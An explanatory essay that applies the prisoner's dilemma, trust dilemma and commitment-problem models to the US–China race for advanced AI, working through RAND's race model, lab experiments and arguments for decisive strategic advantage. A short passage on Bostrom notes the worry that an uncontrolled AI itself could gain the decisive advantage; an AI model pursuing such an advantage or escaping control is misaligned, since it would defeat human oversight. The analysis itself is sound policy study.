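# Winner-Take-All Expectations and the Prisoner's Dilemma in the International AI Race

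## The prisoner's dilemma and the idea of a decisive advantage

The international AI race is the competition among states, above all the United States and China, to build the most advanced artificial intelligence first. They are trying to build transformative AI, a broad term for AI that changes economies and military power as much as the industrial revolution did. Two narrower terms are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people, and superintelligence, which means AI far more capable than humans in almost every domain.

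Many officials, executives and analysts expect that the first state to build such a system will gain lasting military and economic dominance, and that whoever comes second will get little or nothing. Governments that expect this will act on it whether or not it is correct. They see more to gain by rushing ahead of a cautious rival, and more to lose by staying cautious while the rival rushes. These two incentives are the basis of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

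### The prisoner's dilemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes two bank robbers held in separate cells. A prosecutor makes each the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If neither confesses, both get only short sentences on a firearms charge. Each robber is better off confessing whatever the other does, but if both confess, both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent.

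Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that was studying game theory for possible use in nuclear strategy. Albert Tucker added the prison story and the name.

In the AI race, the two choices are to restrain, which means developing AI at a cautious pace, and to accelerate, which means going faster at the expense of safety. Each state ends up with one of four payoffs:

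- R, the reward, if both states restrain
- T, if it accelerates while its rival restrains
- P, the punishment, if both accelerate
- S, the sucker's payoff, if it restrains while its rival accelerates

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. In the matrix below, 4 is a state's best outcome and 1 its worst, and each cell lists State A's payoff before State B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B accelerates |
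|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | R, R (3, 3) | S, T (1, 4) |
| **A accelerates** | T, S (4, 1) | P, P (2, 2) |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by accelerating. If B accelerates, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by accelerating. Accelerating is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning that it beats the alternative whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both states accelerate and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had restrained.

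Mutual acceleration is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. If A alone slows down, it drops from 2 to 1. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either state can move from 3 to 4 by accelerating while the other holds back.

The argument holds even if neither state misreads the other, and each state needs to know only its own payoffs. A state accelerates even when it is certain its rival will hold back, so reassurance does not help solve a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once.

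Both sides can also end up cheating when only one wants to exploit the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a lopsided version of the dilemma in which one player prefers mutual cooperation to cheating, but would still rather cheat than be cheated. If that player knows that cheating is its opponent's dominant strategy, it will cheat too. Applied to AI, this means that both governments will accelerate if one sees an advantage worth seizing and the other knows it.

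### The trust dilemma

Swapping the ranking of the two best outcomes produces a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each side likes mutual restraint best (R > T > P > S).

| Trust dilemma | B restrains | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | R, R (4, 4) | S, T (1, 3) |
| **A accelerates** | T, S (3, 1) | P, P (2, 2) |

Neither state has a dominant strategy here. A does best by restraining if B restrains (4 against 3) and by accelerating if B accelerates (2 against 1). Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both Nash equilibria, and which one the states reach depends on their expectations.

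The name "stag hunt" comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag only if all of them hold their positions. If one runs off after a rabbit, the others go hungry. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) asked why a hunter would expect a companion to give up the outcome that everyone likes best. The companion might not understand the situation, might be unable to resist a rabbit, or might doubt somebody else in the group. Voicing that doubt makes things worse because it gives the others a reason to expect defection, and so to defect first.

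The two games look alike to an outside observer because frightened states can end up racing in both, but they call for different remedies. In a trust dilemma, as Jervis observes, inspection can do much to secure cooperation, because each side is ready to cooperate once it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspection has to come with something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for cheating or the prospect of playing again. Jervis notes that indefinite repetition can make a prisoner's dilemma behave much like a stag hunt.

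### Temptation and fear

Jervis's main contribution was to consider the size of the payoffs as well as their order. He argued that cooperation becomes more likely when states gain less by exploiting others and lose less when exploited. It also becomes more likely when both sides gain more from cooperating, when both lose more if cooperation breaks down, and when each expects the other to cooperate.

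The argument about AI depends mostly on two of these quantities, temptation and fear. Temptation (T − R) is what a state gains by accelerating instead of restraining itself when its rival restrains itself. (Textbooks often call the payoff T alone "temptation.") Fear (P − S) is what a state loses by restraining itself instead of accelerating when its rival accelerates. Both are positive in a prisoner's dilemma, while in a trust dilemma temptation is negative and fear is positive. Jervis also discusses a third game, Chicken, in which mutual defection is the worst outcome. Temptation is positive and fear is negative in Chicken, so a state that is sure its rival will accelerate does better to restrain itself.

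A state seldom knows what its rival will do, so it has to weigh the possibilities. Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains. The expected gain from accelerating instead of restraining is then

*p* × (T − R) + (1 − *p*) × (P − S).

When temptation and fear are both positive, the sum is positive at every value of *p*, and the state accelerates. In a trust dilemma the sum can go either way, and restraint pays only if

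*p* > (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

If the numbers in the trust matrix measure value and not just rank, fear is 2 − 1 = 1 and R − T is also 1, so a state should restrain itself if it puts the chance of the rival's restraint above one half. If the sucker's payoff falls from 1 to −7 and the other payoffs stay the same, fear rises to 9 and the threshold to nine tenths. Neither state has become greedier, and both still prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, but each must now be more than 90 percent confident that the other will restrain itself before doing the same. The belief that coming second means ruin can therefore prevent cooperation even between states that do not want to dominate.

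Jervis thought that what a player stands to lose by being exploited drives such conflicts more than anything else. A hunter who will starve without food today is likely to chase the rabbit, however much he trusts his companions. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does before responding, which in effect turns a simultaneous choice into a sequence of moves. Jervis's example is the American debate over a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, or "the super", in which the two sides disagreed about how bad S would be. Opponents thought the country had enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters answered: "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain."

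A state can also try to reduce its rival's fear. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American defense analysts argued that both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, because a less vulnerable opponent has less reason to strike first.

The temptation to exploit a rival depends on whether a state can turn a lead into something worth having. Jervis points out that having more arms than a rival brings little if the state cannot convert the surplus into political gains such as territory, or would not value those gains much. Exploitation can also frighten third parties. Bismarck had trouble getting other powers to help him preserve the status quo after 1871 because they remembered his earlier aggression.

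All these quantities affect decisions through what leaders believe about them. According to Jervis, decision makers act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are. They can also leave out part of the payoff matrix. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum in which W. G. Nicholson compared three cases for building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build. If both built, Britain would spend a good deal of money and be no better off, but if only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. Nicholson therefore favored building. He never considered R, the payoff if neither country built. He had estimated fear, the difference between P and S, but without R he could not estimate temptation or tell which game Britain was in.

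### Three kinds of advantage

The strength of temptation and fear in the AI race depends on what a lead would bring. Writers on the subject use three terms for this, which are easy to confuse.

First-mover advantage is how much more arriving first is worth than arriving second. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) defines it as A − B, where A is the payoff to the country that develops AGI first and B is the payoff to the other country. The report assumes B is positive because the second country can adopt AGI once it exists. A and B are present values, so each combines a country's payoffs over time into a single number. A huge lead that lasts two years could therefore produce the same A − B as a modest lead that lasts thirty.

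First-mover advantage (A − B), which compares two finishing positions, is also different from temptation (T − R), which is what a state gains by changing its pace. A faster pace improves the odds of finishing first but doesn't guarantee it, and it makes the race more dangerous.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Mateusz, in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that advocates of racing usually choose other words. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority", and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner of "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz treats these phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's, but that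 seems hasty, since a country could have robust military superiority over a rival and still be unable to dictate to it.

Mateusz's own examples show how wide that gap can be. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but failed in all three to secure the political outcome it wanted. Stopping a rival's AI program might take less power than settling who governs a country, which was the aim in those wars. Still, they show that a ratio of power is not very informative unless we know what the power is for. Third parties also matter. According to AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, power became massively concentrated in a few leading nations during the Industrial Revolution, but there were always several of them and they kept one another in check.

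*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), another RAND report, introduced the term in its title for a situation in which AI capability, its use across the economy and investment reinforce one another until the follower, falling ever further behind, can't feasibly restore the balance in time to matter. Whether a lead becomes decisive depends on whether it is growing or shrinking. A 40 percent lead that halves every five years will be 10 percent after ten years, while a 5 percent lead that doubles every five years will be 20 percent, so only the second is on a path to being decisive.

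A lead may therefore be large but brief. In the essay version of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma cites Britain's monopoly on industrial machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors as commanding leads that eroded through imitation and diffusion (the spread of a technology to rivals and through an economy). Sytsma uses "first-mover advantage" only for temporary leads, but the wider sense, A − B, also includes lasting ones. A lead may also last without being coercive. Sytsma's model tracks income gaps and leaves out military power. A country could fall further behind in income every year and still have nuclear weapons that keep the leader from giving it orders.

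### The racers and what restraint would mean

Game models usually treat the United States and China as single players. But *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, stresses that private companies do much of the work at the frontier. Their commercial incentives help determine how the technology develops and spreads. Abraham and colleagues handle this by assuming that governments guide their companies' choices and can always speed up development by moving resources away from risk mitigation. This keeps the model simple, but it leaves out the possibility that a government wants restraint and cannot impose it on its own firms.

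The two countries may also want different things. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that the United States focuses more on building frontier models and China more on deploying models widely. Writing in early 2025, Mateusz found no clear statement from the Chinese Communist Party on whether it would pursue AI that could deliver world dominance. If China values coming first less than American planners suppose, the two countries' payoffs differ and the symmetric matrices above are only approximations.

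Restraint can mean different policies. In RAND's race model, it means a baseline pace that keeps risk mitigation in place, and one of the two countries still eventually gets AGI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) considers a stricter form, a moratorium on superintelligence. In one of the paper's strategic worlds, both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears that the other will use the pause to pull ahead.

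How strong that fear should be depends on whether the prize is as large and lasting as the dilemma assumes. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* says that national security circles picture a sprint to the first AGI, which one country will reach within a few years. The paper instead predicts a marathon, in which countries compete over how widely they use AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises an extreme outcome of the sprint: a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could turn international politics from anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, into a hierarchy with itself at the top. If that is the prize, T is enormous and S may mean the loss of sovereignty. If leads fade, or if they last but give no power to coerce, both payoffs are closer to those of ordinary economic and military rivalry, where the risks of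 haste could outweigh the gain from being first.

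## How a winner-take-all prize creates temptation and fear

A state's reasons to accelerate depend on how much it expects to gain by coming first and how much extra speed would improve its chances. Abraham and colleagues combine these two factors in a small game with four quantities. Temptation and fear can both be calculated from the game by subtraction, which shows what would reduce each.

### The RAND model

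Two countries choose once, at the same time, whether to restrain or accelerate. Exactly one of them will develop AGI, and they agree about its benefits and dangers. Four quantities determine the payoffs:

- A, the prize for the country that develops AGI first
- B, the prize for the other country, which is smaller but still positive
- x, the chance that a restrained country still comes first against an accelerating one, which lies between 0 and 0.5
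- c, the shared danger cost, which both countries pay if either accelerates

The danger includes misuse, such as new biological weapons, an AGI that nobody controls, and conflict between great powers.

When both countries move at the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. The expected payoffs are therefore:

- R = 0.5A + 0.5B, if both restrain
- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c, if the state accelerates alone
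- P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c, if both accelerate
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c, if the rival accelerates alone

If both accelerate, neither improves its odds, so P is just R minus the danger cost. Subtracting R from T, and S from P, gives:

Temptation = T − R = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

Fear = P − S = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

The term (0.5 − x) is the amount by which accelerating raises a state's chance of coming first. Against a restrained rival, the chance rises from 0.5 to 1 − x. Against an accelerating rival, it rises from x to 0.5, which is the same increase. Multiplying that increase by the first-mover advantage, A − B, gives the value of the extra speed.

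A prisoner's dilemma requires T > R > P > S. R is always above P because c is positive, and P is always above S because A exceeds B and x is below 0.5. That leaves T > R, which holds when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If c is larger than the left side, temptation is negative and the game is a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

In this model, raising the danger cost can reduce or even remove temptation, but it does not affect fear. A state that accelerates while its rival restrains itself creates a danger that would not otherwise exist, and is exposed to it too. If the rival is already accelerating, the danger exists whatever the state does, so restraint would worsen its odds without making it safer. Reducing both temptation and fear requires a smaller gap between the prizes or a smaller gain from speed.

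### A worked example

Suppose A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.3 and c = 10. An accelerating state then has a 70 percent chance of beating a restrained one. The payoffs are R = 50 + 10 = 60, T = 70 + 6 − 10 = 66, P = 60 − 10 = 50, and S = 30 + 14 − 10 = 34. Temptation (T − R) is 6 and fear (P − S) is 16, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

The table compares this game with four variations. The last column shows how confident a state must be that its rival will show restraint before restraint becomes the better choice. In this model, that threshold simplifies to fear divided by c.

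| Game | A, B | x | c | T | R | P | S | Temptation | Fear | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100, 20 | 0.30 | 10 | 66 | 60 | 50 | 34 | 6 | 16 | Never enough |
| Double the danger | 100, 20 | 0.30 | 20 | 56 | 60 | 40 | 24 | −4 | 16 | 80% |
| Closer prizes | 70, 50 | 0.30 | 10 | 54 | 60 | 50 | 46 | −6 | 4 | 40% |
| Less gain from speed | 100, 20 | 0.45 | 10 | 54 | 60 | 50 | 46 | −6 | 4 | 40% |
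| Winner takes all | 120, 0 | 0.30 | 10 | 74 | 60 | 50 | 26 | 14 | 24 | Never enough |

Doubling the danger produces a trust dilemma, and some critics of racing think the real danger is already high enough to do so. But fear is still 16, and a state should hold back only if it is more than 80 percent sure that its rival will too. Two governments with a history of mistrust could easily be less sure than that and race anyway.

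Changing the prizes to 70 and 50 also produces a trust dilemma, but a much easier one to solve. The prizes still add up to 120, so R and P do not change. The payoff for accelerating alone falls and the payoff for being cheated rises, so restraint makes sense for a side that is more than 40 percent confident the other will also show restraint. Making speed less useful, by raising x to 0.45, gives the same payoffs.

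If the winner gets the whole 120, R and P again stay the same, but temptation more than doubles and fear rises by half. The danger cost would now have to exceed 24, instead of 16, to end the prisoner's dilemma. So a winner-take-all expectation can make cheating more attractive and being cheated worse, without changing what the two states get when both cooperate or both cheat.

B could also be below zero, contrary to RAND's assumption, if leaders expect the loser to forfeit its independence. With A = 100 and B = −100, fear is 40, and only a danger cost above 40 would remove temptation. However, speed is never worth more than half the gap between the prizes, even if the faster country always wins (x = 0), because a country that matches its rival's pace already has an even chance of winning.

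The claim that danger does not affect fear depends on two simplifications. The first, which Abraham and colleagues acknowledge, is that c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If c is instead 10 when one accelerates and 20 when both do, P falls to 40 while S stays at 34, so fear drops from 16 to 6. If c reaches 30 when both accelerate, fear becomes −4 and the game turns into Chicken.

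The second simplification is that both countries face the danger c even when the restrained one wins. A country that kept its safeguards might build a safer system, so that the danger would arise only if an accelerating country came first. Fear in the original game would then be 13 instead of 16, because a cautious state would keep a 30 percent chance of a safe outcome. Temptation would rise from 6 to 9, because the accelerating state would escape the danger whenever it lost. This matters for policy because, if caution provides some safety even against a reckless rival, more danger does weaken fear, though only slightly in this example.

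The two states may also disagree about the danger. Suppose one thinks c is 20 and the other thinks it is 10. This creates the lopsided dilemma again, in which the less worried state accelerates and the other, with a fear of 16, follows. Convincing only one government of the danger is therefore not enough. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs a shared assessment of the risks and ways for each country to check what the other is doing.

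### Why the winner cannot promise restraint

The gap between A and B depends partly on what the winner can do to the loser. Suppose that AGI is worth 70 to the country that develops it and 50 to the country that adopts it later, as in the game with closer prizes. Now suppose the winner can use its lead to take 30 from the loser, by threatening it or dictating the terms of trade. The prizes become 100 and 20, and the states are back in the original prisoner's dilemma. Each state worries about its rival's gains only because a stronger rival could harm it.

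This bears on an old dispute in international relations. Structural realists hold that states care largely about how they do compared with their rivals (relative gains). Neoliberal institutionalists hold that states care mainly about how well they do themselves (absolute gains), and so expect more cooperation. Scholars had generally traced the disagreement to different assumptions about what states want, but Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, used a simple game to trace it to the constraints states face. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay by a political scientist, draws on Powell's later work to add that how much a state worries about relative gains depends on its security environment, and so needs explaining too. A rival's extra growth does little harm unless the rival can use it for coercion, in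 which case even a state with no ambition to dominate has to worry about relative gains.

Both states would gain if the eventual winner could promise in advance not to take the 30. They would then be in the game with closer prizes, where they could settle on mutual restraint and get 60 each instead of 50. But no authority can enforce the promise, and whoever wins will be in a strong position to break it. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes the same difficulty between a rising state and a declining one. The rising state would like to guarantee that it won't exploit its future position, and the declining state would like to accept, but both know the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state is dominant. The declining state may therefore attack while it still can.

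In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) models how a shift in power can lead to war. Two states divide a stream of benefits each period. Either can go to war to lock in an expected share, but war destroys part of the stream. A state that is weak now but growing stronger has to offer its opponent enough to prevent an attack. It can make concessions today and promise more later, but the opponent has no reason to believe promises that the rising state will be strong enough to break. Bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, the amount the states save by not fighting.

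For states that care about the future almost as much as the present, the condition for preventive war is

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning a war and d is the fraction of the benefits that war destroys. Suppose that war destroys a fifth, and that each side has an even chance of winning today. By fighting now, the declining state can expect half of the remaining 0.8, or 0.4 of the stream. If the rising state's chance later climbs to 70 percent, it can demand 0.56 and leave its opponent 0.44, which is better than war. If its chance climbs to 80 percent, it can demand 0.64 and leave only 0.36, so the declining state fights. Small shifts in power leave room for a peaceful bargain. If war would destroy half the benefits or more, no shift is large enough to make it worthwhile.

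In Powell's model, both sides judge each other correctly and know the balance of power and where it is heading, yet war can still follow. Better intelligence about a rival's intentions would therefore not solve the problem, because even an honest government cannot guarantee how it will act once it is more powerful.

Powell found the same mechanism behind first-strike advantages. A state that bargains instead of attacking shifts power toward its adversary by giving it the chance to strike first. Restraint in the AI race has a similar effect. In the original example, a state that holds back while its rival accelerates raises the rival's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 percent. The parallel is not exact, because Powell's states respond to a coming shift with war, whereas a state that fears losing an AI race can also speed up. A state would lose less by speeding up than by fighting, so states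 that cannot make binding promises would probably race before they fought.

The speed of the shift also matters when states bargain over a source of power. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in the Six-Day War of 1967. The political scientist James Fearon had shown that such states need never fight if each small concession changes the military balance only slightly, because they can adjust the terms step by step. Bargaining can break down if one concession, such as a mountain pass, changes the balance suddenly. Powell calculated that, when war destroys a fraction d of the benefits, the jump has to be at least d / (1 − d) to guarantee a war. He thought jumps of that size less plausible for territory. People who expect a winner-take-all AI race, however, expect such a jump. Abraham and colleagues define AGI as involving a discontinuous change from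 existing AI.

A rising state can also limit its own future power instead of promising not to use it. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, points out that states often do this by creating demilitarized zones or abandoning arms programs, and asks why they don't always do so. For AI, the equivalent would be a limit on the capability itself. A state can still respond after its rival violates a demilitarized zone, but a limit on AI is less reassuring if a single violation could settle the contest.

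### When winning ends the game

Repetition helps rivals cooperate because each can punish the other later for cheating. This doesn't work in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Neither player can later punish cheating in that round, so both cheat. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

A decisive prize weakens the threat of punishment even when nobody knows which round will be the last. Abraham and colleagues treat the arrival of AGI as a one-time event that ends the game, so a state that cheats and wins never faces punishment. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* argues more generally that if one side can eliminate the other, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because the loser won't survive to play a second round.

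In the repeated version of the RAND model, the countries choose a pace in each round. The variable *p*, previously the chance that a rival restrains, is now the probability that AGI does *not* arrive in a given round. Until AGI arrives, the countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress. A country's return in a round is C when both restrain, D when both accelerate, and F when it accelerates alone.

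Abraham and colleagues first assume that each country picks one pace and keeps it until AGI arrives. Neither country then gains by abandoning mutual restraint if

[(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

The second bracket is temptation, which is 6 in the original example. At *p* = 0.9, AGI takes ten rounds to arrive on average, and the left side is (0.1 / 0.9) × 6, or about 0.67. Restraint must therefore yield at least that much more per round than accelerating alone. At *p* = 0.5, AGI takes two rounds on average, and the required difference rises to 6. With the winner-take-all prizes of 120 and 0, temptation is 14, and the required difference is about 1.6 at *p* = 0.9 and 14 at *p* = 0.5.

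This condition is hard to meet because it requires C to be larger than F. A country that rushes products to market while its rival holds back may well earn more in the meantime, unless accidents or public distrust cancel the gain. If F is larger than C, fixed restraint fails at every value of *p* as long as temptation is positive.

Countries that can react to each other have better prospects. In a strategy known as the grim trigger, both restrain until one of them cheats, and then both accelerate for good. Rearranging RAND's condition, this keeps both countries restrained if

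c + [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (C − D) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + *p*(F − D).

Setting the interim returns to zero isolates the effect of the prize. A state that cheats gets T if AGI arrives in that round, which happens with probability 1 − *p*. Otherwise its rival starts accelerating too, and the cheater can expect only P. In the original example, cheating is worth 0.1 × 66 + 0.9 × 50 = 51.6 at *p* = 0.9, and 0.5 × 66 + 0.5 × 50 = 58 at *p* = 0.5. Both are less than the 60 a state can expect from continued restraint, so the threat of retaliation deters cheating even though a single play of this game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

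With winner-take-all prizes, cheating is worth 52.4 at *p* = 0.9, where the threat still deters it, and 62 at *p* = 0.5, where the threat fails. The larger prize adds most to a government's reason to cheat when AGI seems close, because a cheater then has a good chance of winning before anyone can respond.

These calculations assume that the rival notices the cheating after one round. Suppose that *p* is 0.9 and a state can accelerate in secret for several rounds. In the original example, the state gains by cheating if the secret lasts at least ten rounds, by which time there is about a 65 percent chance that AGI has arrived. With winner-take-all prizes, six rounds are enough. An inspection system therefore has to catch violations faster when the prize is more decisive.

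RAND's model may also overestimate how well punishment deters cheating, because *p* stays the same whatever pace the countries choose. If acceleration brings AGI sooner as well as improving the odds of being first, cheating also leaves less time to respond. Abraham and colleagues note that *p* may change as knowledge accumulates. As *p* approaches 1, cooperation becomes stable provided that C is greater than D, meaning that countries benefit more from mutual restraint than from mutual acceleration in the period before AGI arrives. Governments that expect AGI to be far off are therefore better placed to reach an agreement than those that expect it soon.

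### Temptation and fear in the laboratory

In theory, any temptation and fear, however small, should make a player defect in a prisoner's dilemma played once. People often cooperate anyway, so experiments can measure how the payoffs affect cooperation. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, analyzed 96 studies of the game with more than 3,500 participants. She used an index of risk, (P − S) / P, which measures fear as a share of the punishment payoff, and an index of temptation, (T − R) / T. Risk best explained the differences in cooperation among games played once, while temptation best explained them among games with a fixed number of repetitions.

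Across 73 games that people played once or with changing partners, cooperation was about 2.6 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in the risk index and about 2.9 points higher for each 0.1 increase in an efficiency index, (R − P) / R. The temptation index had practically no effect. By these estimates, moving from prizes of 100 and 20 to winner-take-all prizes of 120 and 0 would lower cooperation by about four points, almost entirely because of fear.

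In an article for LSE Business Review, Mengel concluded that fear of being the "sucker" usually prevents cooperation more than greed does. One of her examples is the British game show *Golden Balls*, in which two finalists each choose whether to split or steal a jackpot. If one player steals, the other gets nothing whether they split or steal. Temptation is therefore large but fear is zero, and researchers found surprisingly high rates of cooperation.

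This fits Jervis's view that the danger of exploitation drives conflict, but later work has weakened the evidence. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that only 66 of the 73 games were strict prisoner's dilemmas. When they analyzed only those 66, the estimated effect of risk fell by almost half. In the 36 of them where mutual cooperation also gave the highest combined payoff (2R > T + S), the estimated effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. The RAND race always meets this condition, because 2R exceeds T + S by 2c. Mengel's main result is therefore weakest in the games most like the AI race.

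Gächter and colleagues also ran new experiments with 1,993 people. In the main ones, they used eight games that varied risk, temptation and efficiency separately. One group of students and one group of online workers played all eight without learning the results until the end. Another 1,609 online workers played just one game each. Four of the games show the pattern:

| Game | T | R | P | S | Students | Online, eight games | Online, one game |
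|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 600 | 500 | 200 | 90 | 49% | 59% | 61% |
| More risk | 600 | 500 | 200 | 20 | 45% | 60% | 64% |
| More temptation | 800 | 500 | 200 | 90 | 36% | 47% | 59% |
| Less efficiency | 600 | 500 | 400 | 180 | 38% | 50% | 47% |

The percentages are the shares who cooperated. Lowering the sucker's payoff from 90 to 20 made little difference. Across all eight games, each 0.1 increase in the temptation index reduced cooperation by four to five percentage points among people who could compare several games, but had no significant effect on people who played only once.

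These results are a poor guide to how governments would respond to the prospect of ruin. Participants typically earned a few dollars or pounds, and even the worst outcome paid them something. We can learn little about a state that expects to lose its independence from a finding that people don't much mind getting 20 instead of 90. Still, the experiments don't support the idea that fear outweighs every other consideration in all prisoner's dilemmas.

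Efficiency, the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, was the only factor that raised cooperation in every group. People also tended to expect more cooperation from others when that gain was larger. In the RAND model, the corresponding gain, R − P, is the shared danger cost c. More danger doesn't change the fear of being cheated, but it increases what the two states save by both showing restraint, which is the payoff difference people in these experiments responded to most consistently.

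## The case that the first state to build advanced AI will dominate

Temptation and fear both grow with the gap between the winner's prize and the loser's. People who expect that gap to be vast usually reason in four steps:

1. AI takes over AI research, and progress speeds up.
2. The leader gets there first, so its lead in capability widens.
3. The leader turns capability into power, through weapons, cyberattacks, industry or persuasion.
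4. The leader uses that power, or threatens to, before its rivals can recover.

A government can doubt this chain of reasoning and still act on it. In the earlier example, with x = 0.3 and c = 10, a government might think the prizes will probably be close (70 and 50) but could turn out to be winner-take-all (120 and 0). If it puts the chance of winner-take-all above 30 percent, its temptation is positive and it is in a prisoner's dilemma.

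### Bostrom's takeoff argument

Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in *Superintelligence*. He uses "takeoff" for the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and describes its speed with a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, human researchers supply nearly all the effort. Once the system contributes more to its own improvement than people do, a point Bostrom calls the crossover, each gain adds to the effort behind the next one. Progress then accelerates unless recalcitrance rises just as fast. This rapid, self-reinforcing progress is called an intelligence explosion.

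Whether the front-runner gains a decisive strategic advantage depends on how long takeoff lasts compared with its lead. If takeoff lasts hours or days, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects can go through it together without any of them getting far ahead. A takeoff of months or a few years could produce either outcome. Bostrom found that in past races for technologies such as atomic bombs, satellites and long-range missiles, the runner-up typically trailed by a few months to a few years.

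Bostrom argues that a lead in AI could differ from past technological leads, none of which gave a country control of the world. He says human organizations become harder to run as they grow, because their members have interests of their own and may leak secrets. The parts of an AI system need not have separate interests, so a project that relies on AI could grow without these problems.

Bostrom's front-runner is a project, which could belong to a state or a company, and he worried mainly that the AI itself would end up with the advantage. Applying his argument to a race between states therefore requires the further assumption that the winning government keeps control of its AI.

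### Faster research and a wider lead

Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* applies the idea to the United States and China. He expects AI to speed up AI research so much that superintelligence arrives about a year after AGI, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, one part of the series, he argues that a few months could then separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones, so a lead that short might be decisive.

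Some experts expect this acceleration. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would be over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. The paper also describes how AI could improve algorithms, chip designs and chip manufacturing capacity, while better AI attracts more investment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei wrote that progress had sped up drastically since about that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build its successors.

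However, faster progress doesn't by itself widen a lead. If both countries improve at the same exponential rate, with one a few months behind, the ratio between their capabilities stays constant. The ratio grows only if the growth rate itself keeps rising or the leader has something the follower can't get.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei differ on what American dominance depends on. Aschenbrenner emphasizes secrecy. In 2024 he thought China could make good enough AI chips and outbuild the United States in electricity, since in a decade it had added about as much generating capacity as the United States had in total. He expected Western laboratories to have better algorithms, but thought their security was so poor that China could steal them. He thought China might even steal a finished AI system that could do AI research, start its own intelligence explosion and overtake the United States by being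 less cautious. His forecast of American dominance therefore depends on much better security.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote of a "runaway advantage", in which each generation of AI helps design the next and the leader becomes hard to catch. He thought China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period would probably fall within those years. On this view, a follower could know what to build but lack the hardware to do it.

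### From capability to power

The argument has to explain how a lead in AI becomes a military lead, since a better AI model is not itself a weapon. Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition defeated it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies that Iraq could have imagined, such as guided munitions, sensors and tank sights.

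He then argues that billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per year, a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's. This argument is more modest than his claim about months because it does not require the fastest kind of intelligence explosion.

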